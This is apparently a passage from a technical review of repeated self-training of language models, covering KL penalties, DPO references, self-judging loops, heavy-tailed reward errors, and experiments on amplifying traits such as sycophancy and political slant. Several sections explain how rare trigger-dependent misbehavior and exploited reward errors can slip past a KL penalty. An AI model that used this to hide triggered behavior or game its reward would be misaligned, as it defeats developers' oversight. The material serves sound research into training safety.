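Chen and colleagues proved the corresponding results for their setting. If the preferences rank the answers consistently and the reference moves fully, the best-ranked answer eventually takes all the probability. With a partly fixed reference, the model keeps some variety, but it comes arbitrarily close to a single answer as ρ approaches 1 or the penalty weakens. Their conclusion that the choice of reference model can do little to prevent this concentration is too pessimistic for moderate settings. Win rates differ by at most 1, so in their dynamics the odds of one answer over another can exceed those in the fixed base model by at most a factor of exp(1/(β(1 − ρ))), where β is the penalty strength (the inverse of their β). If β is 1 and ρ is 0.5, that factor is 7.4, and a cleaner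 base model still gives a cleaner result.

If preferences run in a circle, the share of a trait may never settle. For example, raters might prefer flattering answers to blunt ones, detailed answers to flattering ones, and blunt answers to detailed ones. Chen and colleagues proved that in a symmetric three-way circle with a fully moving reference, the model keeps oscillating whenever any of the compared answers come from the current model. They also simulated the dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, with four candidate answers per question. Of the resulting preference sets, 118 contained circles and 4,924 ranked the answers consistently. Raising ρ or weakening the penalty produced more oscillation in the sets with circles and less variety in the consistent sets. The simulations used tables of win rates and did not involve training a language model.

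According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) periodically replaces the reference with a weighted average of the current model and the previous reference. Chen and colleagues cite this method as an example of the practice they model, but unlike TR-DPO's average, their blend always includes the original base model. Without the base model, and with a weight of 0.1 on the current model, flattery in the reference grows by about 6% at each update in the example. Gradual updates of this kind slow the growth but do not cap it.

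### The reference inside DPO

DPO never computes a separate reward. Its built-in pull toward the reference comes from solving the formula for *P*\* backward. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of *P*\*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a question. In a comparison between two answers the constant cancels. DPO therefore uses the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference as the reward, and fits it to the comparisons. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

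$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} - \beta\log\frac{P(l)}{Q(l)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The best fit makes this probability equal to the actual rate at which one answer beats the other. If a judge prefers the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, the log-odds of that preference are 0.41, and the model's log-odds of flattery rise by 0.41/β. With β at 0.4, flattery rises from 1% to 2.7% in one round. With β at 0.1, the value in the Guide's example code, it rises to 37%. So a mild preference in the judge can change the model a lot if the penalty is weak.

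The protection is weaker than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the loss is computed only on the answers in the training pairs, so it does not directly limit changes in behavior that those pairs don't show. Second, if each question has only one comparison and the model can fit them all, the loss keeps falling as the ratios grow, so the length of training limits the shift more than beta does. Identity preference optimization was meant to reduce this overfitting by giving the ratio a fixed target.

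A fixed reference can also stall DPO. If the preferred answer has almost no probability under the reference, a small increase in its probability under the trained model makes its log-ratio very large. The loss is then close to zero and training nearly stops. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations* describes this failure in the late stage of training.

In iterative DPO, each round's model usually becomes the reference for the next round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that any bias noisy preferences put into that model becomes part of the next round's objective. This is consistent with the experiments by Roe and colleagues, in which traits grew when both the reference and the starting weights moved.

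### Models that judge their own outputs

So far the reward has stayed the same from round to round. In some self-training loops, however, the current model also scores the answers, and a model that flatters more may come to rate flattery more highly. In that case, a fixed reference is no longer enough to keep the trait bounded.

A simple model, again only an illustration, shows where the limit lies. Let *d* be the shift in the log-odds of flattery relative to a fixed reference. The judge gives flattery a constant advantage *b*, plus *c* for every unit by which the model has already shifted. The next round's shift is

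$$d_{\text{next}} = \frac{b + c\,d}{\beta}$$

If *c* is below β, the shift settles at *b*/(β − *c*). Otherwise it grows without limit. With *b* = 0.5β, flattery that starts at 1% settles at 2.7% if *c* = 0.5β and at 60% if *c* = 0.9β. If *c* = β, the shift grows exactly as it would under a fully moving reference and a constant reward. If *c* = 1.2β, flattery reaches 59% after six rounds, compared with ten rounds when *c* = β.

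The ratio *c*/β thus has the same effect as ρ, the weight on the current model in a partly moving reference. When a model judges itself and its reference also partly moves, the two terms add, and the trait settles only if ρ + *c*/β is below 1. Chen and colleagues' general condition for convergence has the same form. It requires ρ plus a second term to stay below 1, and the second term grows as the penalty weakens or as a larger share of comparisons comes from the current model.

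In a self-judging loop, a larger beta therefore shrinks each round's shift and also makes it more likely that the shifts stop accumulating. Even above the threshold, growth would eventually slow in practice, because a judge that scores from 1 to 10 can give flattery an advantage of at most 9. The size of *c* in a real judge has to be measured, because the theory does not determine it.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an extreme version of self-judging, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. A fixed base model serves as both judge and reference. The optimum raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, which the paper calls sharpening. This shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, which helps if likely answers tend to be good. On MATH, a set of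 competition problems, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini did have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Repeating the step with the same judge and reference changes nothing further.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, studied the version in which the latest model is both the judge and the reference, so the powers multiply across rounds. With beta at 1, each round squares the model's probabilities, and after three rounds the starting probabilities have been raised to the eighth power. Fu and colleagues argue that this concentration is why self-rewarding training succeeds, because the influence of a poor starting model fades and the model becomes stable. But their single-step analysis counts a model as failing if it gives its most probable answer a probability of no more than one half, regardless of whether that answer is good.

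Whether a rare trait grows or shrinks depends on how varied its wording is compared with the other answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question are the same compliment, word for word, and the other 99% are spread evenly over 9,900 different plain answers. The compliment is then 100 times as likely as any single plain answer. Under the moving reference with beta at 1, its share rises to 50% after one round and to more than 99.9% after two. If instead the compliments were varied and the plain answers all alike, the compliments would disappear just as fast. A developer therefore could not predict the direction from the trait's overall rate.

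### The cost of rare behavior

A KL penalty is often weakest against rare behavior. Raising flattery from 1% to 2% of answers adds only about 0.004 nats of divergence per answer. A behavior that depends on a trigger can add even less on average. If the probability of misbehaving on one prompt in 10,000 rises from one in a million to near certainty, the divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is about 0.0014 nats, roughly a third of the divergence from the increase in flattery.

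The low average divergence is a problem mainly when a developer sets a target for it. With a constant beta, the trigger prompt's rarity reduces the average reward for misbehaving and the average penalty by the same factor, so the optimal behavior on that prompt is the same as if it were common. Misbehavior would need a reward advantage of 13.8β there to reach even odds. But developers often adjust beta during training to hold the average divergence near a target, and a target of 0.1 nats would leave room for more than 70 such triggers. The penalty is also usually estimated from sampled answers, as Lambert explains, and a batch of 500 prompts has a 95% chance of not containing the trigger.

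*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that rare behavior can make a KL penalty fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes entirely from the error and the quality is light-tailed, these models may be no better than the reference in true quality.

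The proof constructs such a model by giving a small probability to answers with extreme errors. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above *t* under the reference is 1/*t*³. A model that gives 1% of its probability to answers with errors above 1,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the reference. If it instead gives one hundred-thousandth of its probability to answers with errors above a million, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, for example if the chance of an error above *t* falls as *e* to the power −*t*, extreme answers are so improbable under the reference that the same gain requires a divergence of nearly 10 nats, and using even rarer answers does not reduce it.

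Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. On 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences also looked approximately normal, while Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover all possible texts, so it cannot rule out extreme scores elsewhere. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

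A simple remedy for a self-training loop is to use a reward with an upper limit, such as a judge's score on a fixed scale. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting rewards can distort training when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading stocks, but flattery is not an obvious example of this.

Limiting the tail does not deal with an ordinary bias toward flattery, however. The result that quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, which holds for light tails, assumes that quality has no upper limit and that errors are independent of it. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they show that errors averaging zero at every level of quality are not enough. In their example, only mediocre answers have noisy scores, so optimizing hard for score selects mediocre answers, because only they ever get extremely high scores. Such dependence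 may explain why other researchers have measured overoptimization, a fall in true quality as optimization continues, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty described so far is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own answers. The *forward* KL divergence swaps the two models and averages over the reference's answers. They differ most when a behavior disappears, as the figures for a trait at 1% in the reference show:

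| Trait's share in the trained model | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 4.6 | infinite |

The direction of the KL penalty makes little difference for small increases in a trait. But under reverse KL, a rare behavior can disappear at a divergence of about 0.01 nats, which is helpful if the behavior is flattery but harmful if it is admitting a mistake.

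Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL divergence, from the training data to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence, from the model to *P*\*, as derived above. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) compared the two directions in a small mathematical model with an old behavior and a new one, each a bell-shaped cluster of outputs. They asked how much of the old behavior survives in each case and what replay (mixing stored examples of the old behavior into training) adds.

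When supervised training uses only new data, the weight on the old behavior falls to zero, even if the model already represents it perfectly, because the data contain no examples of it and any probability assigned to it raises the loss. Replay works only if the old examples enter the training data. If they make up 10% of the data, the trained model puts exactly 10% of its weight on the old behavior. This is the trait model of retained data with a per-round gain of zero. Blending the old behavior into the model's outputs from outside, without changing the training data, guarantees it a minimum share of the outputs, but the weight the model itself learns to put on it still falls to zero.

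Training with reverse KL toward a target that includes the old behavior keeps that behavior at the target's level. Replay does not change this optimum, but it makes a batch less likely to miss the old behavior by chance. If the model shows the old behavior in 1% of its answers, a batch of 64 answers contains no example of it 53% of the time, and the update on that batch is computed as if the new behavior were the only one. Mixing in 10% old examples reduces that chance to about 0.06%. Keeping the objective the same requires corrective weights on the sampled answers, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved that these weights stay small.

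The role of retained data therefore depends on the training method. In a supervised self-training round, the share of retained data determines how much of the old behavior the model keeps. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and corrective weights, the reference and the reward determine the final behavior, and retained examples mainly keep rare behaviors from disappearing by chance. The analysis assumes two well-defined behaviors and mostly concerns training that reaches its optimum, so the percentages are not predictions for language models.

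The same paper shows that a KL penalty may not be enough to preserve an old behavior. It analyzes TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while the model searches for a solution to a single hard problem. The method gives extra weight to high-reward outputs and adds a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. Any positive penalty preserves some of the old behavior when the old and new behaviors share no outputs, but when they overlap, a penalty below a certain threshold lets the old behavior disappear completely. Honest and deceptive answers to the same question can share most of their wording, so the overlapping case is probably more relevant to dispositions such as honesty.

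### Biases already in the reference

A KL penalty pulls the model toward whatever the reference does, including its faults. With a fixed reference and a scoring advantage of 0.5β, a trait that appears in 1% of the reference's responses ends at 1.6%, while one that appears in 10% ends at 15%. The penalty also limits how much a developer can correct a trait by changing the scoring. If flattery is given a 0.5β disadvantage, its share falls only from 10% to 6.3%, and with the same disadvantage a larger β leaves it closer to 10%.

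Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reach the same conclusion about missing behavior in their analysis of OAPL, which samples from a frozen reference and trains toward a reward-weighted version of it. When two behaviors do not overlap, OAPL can only redistribute the probability that the reference already gives them. If the reference never shows one of them, no reward can bring it back, so an honest habit that has vanished from the reference stays lost in every later round.

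They also studied combining a moving reference with a fixed point. In self-distillation fine-tuning, a student model learns from a teacher, which is a gradually updated copy of the student that also sees an expert demonstration. If the demonstration continues to influence the teacher even slightly, and the two models start close enough to the behavior it indicates, both converge to that behavior, so their final error is exactly the error in the demonstration. This analysis includes no reward that pushes the student elsewhere. A constant push toward flattery would shift the end point, as it does for a partly fixed reference.

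The choice of reference therefore matters most when a developer starts a chain of rounds. If an earlier checkpoint flatters less than the latest one, using it as the reference lowers the final share of flattery almost proportionally, as long as flattery is rare. But the earlier checkpoint may also lack skills that later training added, and the penalty would then limit those skills too.

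## Repeated-training experiments that keep human or earlier-round data

In theory, retained data makes a trait level off only if the per-round gain is small enough, and that gain can only be measured by experiment. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived an upper bound on bias growth that a developer can estimate from the first model alone, then tested it by repeatedly training models on images and text.

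### A ceiling from copying error and fresh human data

One example is a photo site with an automatic tagger. Some users write their own tags and others accept the tagger's. The developer then collects all the photos and their tags and trains a new tagger on them. Each round keeps the data from all earlier rounds and adds *m* new examples with human labels and *k* with the latest model's labels.

Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, which can be any measurable quantity, such as the share of female health workers whom the tagger labels as nurses. Their key quantity, δ, limits how far a trained model's bias can differ from that of its training data, on average over training runs and whatever the labels in those data are. They called it calibration error in 2022, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023) renamed it faithfulness error in the conference version. They proved that if δ does not increase as the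 dataset grows, the bias of every later model stays within

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the original human data.

The bound on the model's excess bias is δ/α, where α is the human share of each new batch. If the training data exceed the original bias by *b*, the model trained on them exceeds it by at most *b* + δ. Only a fraction 1 − α of the next batch comes from the model, so that batch exceeds the original bias by at most (1 − α)(*b* + δ). Growth stops when this equals *b*, and the model's excess is then δ/α. With 20% human data in each batch the bound is five times δ, and with 50% it is twice δ.

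Unlike the trait model, this bound requires no minimum share of human data, because δ is a fixed number of percentage points that must cover every level of the trait. In the trait model, the error grows with the trait. With 1% flattery and a gain of 0.2, the first model's error is 0.2 points. A developer who used that as δ would expect flattery to stay below 2% with 20% fresh human data, whereas in the trait model it levels off at 6%. The estimate would hold until the dataset had grown roughly a hundredfold, but it is not a guarantee. Taori and Hashimoto use the first model's error as a practical approximation of δ, while acknowledging that it is only a lower limit.

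### Three tests of the ceiling

How a model chooses its answers affects how closely it reproduces the balance of its training data. Suppose two thirds of the health workers in a dataset are nurses, and the photos give no clue to who is a nurse. A tagger that always picks the most likely label calls everyone a nurse, so the next dataset has a higher share of nurses. A tagger that samples from its probabilities calls about two thirds of them nurses, which keeps the balance roughly the same.

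In the mildest test, a network classified small images, half of which showed dogs. Its training set started at 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 each round. After about 90 rounds, the share of images it labeled as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of each new batch, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset was larger. Both increases in the share labeled as dogs stayed well below the ceiling.

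Taori and Hashimoto then trained each new model on a random 50,000 images from the growing dataset, so the training set stayed the same size. The bias grew more than it had with the whole dataset and came closer to the ceiling. In this task, part of the benefit of accumulation therefore came from having more data, which reduced the copying error. The theory of iterated learning also predicts this benefit when a bias comes from having too few examples.

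Keeping all the original data and adding human labels to every batch made little difference when Taori and Hashimoto tested a model that labeled people in photos of everyday activities, because most of the bias had appeared in the first model. In the activities they chose with a female majority, women made up about 70% of participants on average, but the first model labeled 90% of participants as women. With this error of 20 points, the ceiling on the share labeled as women is above 100% even if humans label half of each new batch, so it provides no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the model labeled 97% as women when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In activities with a male majority, the bias grew toward men.

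The third test is the closest to a language-model loop. GPT-2 small completed sentences from prompts that often lead to toxic text. Each round began from the pretrained weights and added 1,000 human completions and 4,000 model completions to an initial set of 20,000. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus (top-p) sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely completion. They counted toxic completions and also counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text.

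After 13 rounds, toxicity was still 14.5% with sampling. With beam search it fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, although 23% of the human text was toxic, so the loop widened an existing gap in the direction of less toxicity. The number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, compared with 0.1 in the human text. With these batch sizes, the upper limit for beam search after 13 rounds is about 4.8 quotation marks per completion, which the model exceeded. Taori and Hashimoto explain that beam search is not guaranteed to have a small copying error.

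### Overfitting as a remedy

If faithful copying limits bias growth, a developer could try to make the model copy more faithfully. Earlier research had found that image classifiers trained until they fit their training data almost perfectly behave as if they were sampling labels, even though they pick the most likely one. Taori and Hashimoto therefore fine-tuned the beam-search model for five times as long, which cut its training loss from 3.5 to 0.4.

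After the loop, this model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. The number had grown by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.3 without the remedy. However, perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599, and the coherence score fell from 0.35 to 0.26. About 25% of the five-token sequences in the model's output also appeared in its training data, compared with 11% for the ordinary beam-search model and 2% for sampling. Sampling produced 0.6 quotation marks per completion without overfitting, so it is the better option for a developer who can choose how the model generates its training data.

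### Fresh data and the loss of diversity

Taori and Hashimoto always added at least 20% human data. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, varied how much original data remained. They trained a language model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch in each of 50 generations. The original data were 10,000 logic expressions such as "not ( True and False )", all of which evaluate to true, so a program could check every output. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one output into another, relative to length.

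The middle column of the table gives the share of original data in the last training set, calculated from their mixing rules.

| Training set in each generation | Original data at the end | Diversity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Newest outputs only | 0% | all, by generation 39 |
| 90% of the previous set, 10% new outputs | 0.6% | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and every past generation, fixed size | 2% | 30% |
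| Growing set, no fresh data | 2% | 36% |
| Growing set, 10% of each addition fresh | 12% | 22% |
| Growing set, 25% of each addition fresh | 26% | 11% |

The loss of diversity closely tracks the share of original data. The two sets with 2% original data lost similar amounts of diversity, although one had grown to about fifty times the size of the other. Keeping 90% of the previous set protects less than it appears to, because the retained text is mostly generated. The original data shrink by a tenth in every generation, to 35% after ten and below 1% after 45. Diversity held steady for about ten generations and then fell.

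Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data slow the decline but cannot stop it, and they expect every version to lose all its diversity eventually. Their results support only the slowing. In the growing set with 25% fresh data, at least a quarter of the training examples always come from the original distribution, so a model that even roughly reproduces its training data cannot end up repeating a single expression. The decline could equally well level off. They also ran each main configuration only once and sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens even more likely and so slightly reduces diversity in every round.

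Briesch and colleagues also found that the loop strengthened whichever behavior was in the majority. About a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, although it had trained only on true ones. When each generation trained only on the newest outputs, the false expressions disappeared by generation 6. This did not reflect better reasoning, because a loop that started with only false expressions eliminated the true ones in the same way. When the starting mix was even, chance decided which behavior gained a majority. Of five such runs, two shifted toward true expressions, one shifted toward false ones, and two stayed balanced for all ten generations. In a loop like this, with no selection of outputs, flattery that appeared in 1% of responses would be more likely to disappear than to spread.

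### Political slant in GPT-2

Ze Wang and colleagues, whose GPT-2 experiments separated bias growth from model collapse, tested overfitting and retained data side by side. They used 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, with 506 each from left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 trained on these articles and then rewrote each one piece by piece, always choosing the most likely continuation. The next generation trained on the rewritten articles, and so on for ten generations. A classifier then sorted the output into left, center and right. Its macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 out of 1 on real articles.

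Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as center, leaving about 5% left-leaning. After training on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share rose to 53.7%. In the loop, it peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then leveled off. The center share stayed near 35%, so the right-leaning share grew as the left-leaning share shrank. In one example, the first rewrite changed "undocumented immigrants" in the original article to "illegal immigrants", and by generation 4 the text praised Donald Trump as a man of action.

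Wang's group tried three remedies:

- Overfitting, with 25 passes over the data instead of 5 and no regularization, reduced the slant in the early generations but failed in the later ones. Text quality declined even more than without it.
- Preservation, which keeps a random 10% of the real articles in every round, ended with 41.9% right-leaning articles in generation 10.
- Accumulation ended with 42.7%.

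Preservation and Accumulation also largely prevented the loss of text quality. Both ended well below the 53.7% of the first fine-tuned model, though still above the one third in the original articles. The trait model cannot produce this decline with a positive gain, so the gain must have shrunk or reversed after the first round.

The comparison at generation 10 may partly reflect the difference between readable and unreadable articles. Without a remedy, the text had decayed by then into long repetitions of "the president", and nobody knows how well a classifier built on real articles rates such text. The loop was also unusually harsh because, like beam search, it always chose likely text.

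### Retained data that lean one way

Preservation's success depended on a balanced starting set. Wang's group repeated the experiment with 1,518 articles from center outlets only, and compared Preservation with no remedy. Preservation again protected text quality, but the share of center-leaning articles still rose from 72.9% in the first model to 88.2% in generation 10. The group did not report results for Accumulation here, so its performance with one-sided data is unknown.

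Later researchers cite an earlier version of the paper, from October 2024, for the claim that accumulation brings political bias back toward neutral. But the final version warns that recalling real data reinforces a bias if the real data have it too.

Whether the center-leaning result counts as a failure depends on the baseline. The trait grew relative to the first model. But the real articles all came from center outlets, so the first model was much less center-leaning than its original data, and later models moved toward that data. The bias therefore shrank in Taori and Hashimoto's terms. Similarly, if a developer retains human answers that flatter in 5% of cases and the first model flatters in 1%, the retained answers will raise flattery even if every model copies its data perfectly.

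Wang's group also looked inside the networks for the cause of bias growth. Among 9,216 neurons in 66 trained versions of GPT-2, weight changes in 3,243 correlated with changes in slant, 1,033 with changes in quality, and 389 with both. About 364 would overlap by chance if the two sets were unrelated, so the result fits the group's conclusion that the two problems have different causes. However, at the significance level they used, several hundred neurons in each set could be false positives.

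One simulation removed sampling error by drawing 100,000 values in each round. When the fitting procedure gave extra weight to values that the previous model already considered likely, the estimates drifted toward the pretrained model's average and became more concentrated. Without that weighting, they stayed in place. This kind of bias comes from the learner, and retained data can dilute it without removing it.

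### Loops in which users respond to the model

In a deployed product, both the prompts and the answers change between training rounds. If an assistant serves one group of users badly, those users leave and the next round contains fewer of their questions. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added this feedback to repeated training, but imposed the shift in prompts instead of observing real users.

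Their news task draws on the same collection of articles. Each round used 5,000 pairs, in which the model continues a 256-token passage. The share of left-leaning articles among the prompts fell from 40% at the start to 22% in the third round, to mimic left-leaning readers leaving. (One passage of the paper describes the starting set as 60% left-leaning, but its data table and settings give 40%.) The bias score is the share of right-leaning continuations on 1,000 balanced test articles, so a neutral model would score 50%.

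All runs with Llama3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, began with a bias of 55.9%, a text quality of 2.54 out of 3 and an MMLU score of 58.2%. In the runs with human text, real articles replaced the generated ones, but the mix of prompts shifted in the same way.

| Training in each round | Bias, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Quality, round 3 | MMLU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
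| Continuing, generated text | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 2.25 | 56.5% |
| Continuing, human text | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 2.58 | 58.4% |
| Restarting, generated text | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 2.34 | 56.6% |
| Restarting, human text | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% | 2.45 | 58.4% |

In the runs with human text, the changing mix of readers alone raised the bias score by 4 to 5 points. Generated text added a further 11.6 points when training continued from the previous model, but only 4 points when it restarted from the initial weights. This difference suggests that much of the extra growth is passed from one model to the next through the weights.

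MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with continued training and by 1.6 points with restarting. (The paper's text describes drops of about 2 and 5 points, which does not match its own figures.) General knowledge declined about equally in both versions, although bias grew much more in one than in the other. A developer who relied on MMLU alone would have no reason to prefer restarting.

### Accumulation in loops with user feedback

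Accumulating data slowed the growth of political bias in Qwen2.5-1.5B but did not return it to neutral or match the runs trained on human text. In Llama2-7B, accumulation did not reduce the bias when each round continued training from the previous round's model, though the accumulated human text preserved quality. In that setup, the retained data have to undo the bias already in the weights as well as dilute new biased examples.

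Wang, Cai and colleagues present the limited benefit as a disagreement with the October 2024 version of the GPT-2 paper, but the two experiments also retained different data. The GPT-2 set was balanced, whereas this one leaned right from the start and collected more and more right-leaning prompts. Accumulating data like that can do little to pull the model back to the center.

Accumulation did much better on a second task, which measured whether a model prefers knowledgeable answers to creative ones. Creative writing made up 20% of the 2,000 starting examples, and its share fell to zero over five rounds. With accumulation, the preference for uncreative answers stayed close to that of models trained on real data, whether training continued or restarted, probably because the older batches still contained creative writing after the new prompts had stopped asking for any. The raw scores all lay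 between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers rescaled them to fill the whole range, so the plotted differences look larger than they are. ChatGPT had written the creative examples, so the "real" data were partly artificial.

The third task was mathematics. Overall accuracy fell over the rounds, and the gap in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad problems narrowed, mainly because the models got worse at the easy ones. Accumulation slowed both changes. A developer who measured bias only by this gap would have judged the retained data harmful, even though it helped preserve the models' skill.

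### DPO and selective sampling

All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning. In a preliminary experiment, Wang, Cai and colleagues instead ran the news task with DPO, building preference pairs from text quality alone. Over three rounds, the bias score fell from 63.1% to 61.3% when training continued and to 62.5% when it restarted, while quality improved from 2.28 to 2.50 and 2.44, respectively. Without the changing mix of readers, bias rose to 67.6% in the second round and fell to 64.6% in the third.

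They conclude that preference training can reduce bias as it improves quality, but the figures do not support a claim that strong. With 1,000 test articles, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the declines of 1.8 and 0.6 points could be noise. The experiment does suggest that bias need not grow when the selection rule is unrelated to it, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem predicts. It does not show that the same holds when the scoring model favors the trait. Planted traits grew in the repeated DPO runs by Roe and colleagues, which is a reason not to generalize from this experiment.

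Wang, Cai and colleagues propose a method for selecting the training data. The model writes at least four continuations of each prompt, and a reward scores them for fluency and for closeness to the original article's content, with closeness counting three times as much. The method also takes more examples from the group whose share is shrinking. On the news task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it limited bias better than accumulation and three simpler selection rules, whether training continued or restarted. On the creative-writing task, it came second to accumulation.

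Unlike accumulation, this remedy requires the developer to know which group the bias disadvantages, so it cannot correct a bias that nobody has noticed. For news, it also requires the human-written continuation of each article, because the check compares outputs with that text. A developer who has the text could train on it directly, and the runs on human text did better than those on any form of generated data.

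### Share, source and age of the retained data

No single percentage of human data worked everywhere. In GPT-2, 10% reduced a slant below its starting level. For photos of activities, human labels on half of each new batch left the bias at 95%. The main difference was how far each model departed from its training data when that data included the human examples. A developer could measure this gap before starting a loop by training once on human data and comparing how often the trait appears in the model's outputs and in the data. If the gap is large, retaining more of the same data is unlikely to close it.

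Keeping the intermediate generations also made little difference in the GPT-2 experiments. In generation 10, accumulation trains on one batch of real articles and ten batches of generated ones, so 9% of its data are original. Preservation keeps 10%. The two methods ended within a point of each other, although accumulation stored ten times as much generated text and had used far more real data in the early rounds. Briesch and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Earlier generated data can delay a change, because they come from less altered models, but most of the benefit comes from the original data. A developer with limited storage would do better to keep the original set and discard the intermediate outputs.

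Text from a different model is a poor substitute for human text. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's own output with text from Llama3.1-8B, bias still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds of continued training. They report that bias stopped rising when only 20% of the data came from the model itself (the paper defines this ratio in two opposite ways, but the discussion implies this reading). In that setting, their figures show bias jumping from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round, then slowly declining to 67.4%. The jump presumably came from the other model's own bias.

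### Plateau or slow growth

The theory predicts that a trait will level off with a constant retained share and keep rising slowly under accumulation. The language-model experiments are too short to distinguish these outcomes. For a 1% trait with a gain of 0.2, the trait model gives, after three rounds, 1.4% under accumulation and 1.5% with a 30% retained share. After ten rounds, the two differ by only a quarter of a percentage point. Few of these studies repeated their runs, and none could have detected a difference that small.

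A flattening curve also doesn't show that retained data caused the plateau. The slant in GPT-2 flattened after generation 6 with no real data, and so did the bias of Llama3.1-8B with restarting. A trait that already appears in half of the outputs has limited room to grow.

In one experiment, bias did not grow in proportion to its size. Wang, Cai and colleagues first trained Llama2-7B on news sets with either 60% or 80% right-leaning articles and reused the same prompts in every round. Bias rose from 58.0% to 70.6% with the 60% set and from 64.2% to 67.0% with the 80% set. This looks more like movement toward a level set by the model itself, as in iterated learning, than a constant percentage gain.

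These studies differ from the running example in ways that matter more than the choice between the two curves. The political slants all started in more than half of the output, and the lowest starting rate of toxic text was 14.5%, so none of these studies followed a 1% trait. The training loops also lacked a scoring model that rewarded the trait. If a scoring model strongly favored flattery, the 10% of real articles that restrained GPT-2's political slant would be far too little.

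## Repeated-training experiments that change the reference or the starting model

A developer can also change the starting weights or the reference model without changing the training data. Roe and colleagues ran the main experiments on both. They compared restarting each round with continuing from the previous round's weights, and in their DPO runs they also varied the penalty strength while tracking a trait over several rounds.

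### Planted traits and three kinds of training

The researchers made the first model in each chain by fine-tuning on a small set of model-written examples of one trait. The seven traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone they call bliss, caution about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of risky financial advice.

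In one group of supervised runs, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B were trained on the previous model's answers to questions about work, health and other personal dilemmas. In another, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters were trained on free-form documents, to imitate on a small scale pretraining on a web that contains model-written text. The DPO runs used only Qwen3-4B. The researchers did not test every trait with every kind of training. They tested sycophancy, the trait closest to the running example, only in the chat runs.

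GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait, and the 15-point threshold for amplification applies to that score. Most questions were neutral, such as how to make friends. The sycophancy questions invited agreement with bad plans, such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Supervised rounds mostly copy the trait

Each supervised round restarted from the initial model unless stated otherwise. Of 270 document runs, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for caution about Nvidia and two for misalignment. The growth depended on very small training sets. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 training documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

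With more data, the chat models reproduced the trait at about the same level each round. Qwen3-4B's bliss score stayed roughly constant when each round had 250 or 1,000 answers, and in some runs the trait persisted for 20 rounds. In the trait model, this corresponds to a per-round gain close to zero. The rare growth at 30 or 40 examples looks more like sampling luck than a consistent tendency to amplify the trait, because such a small set can easily overrepresent it.

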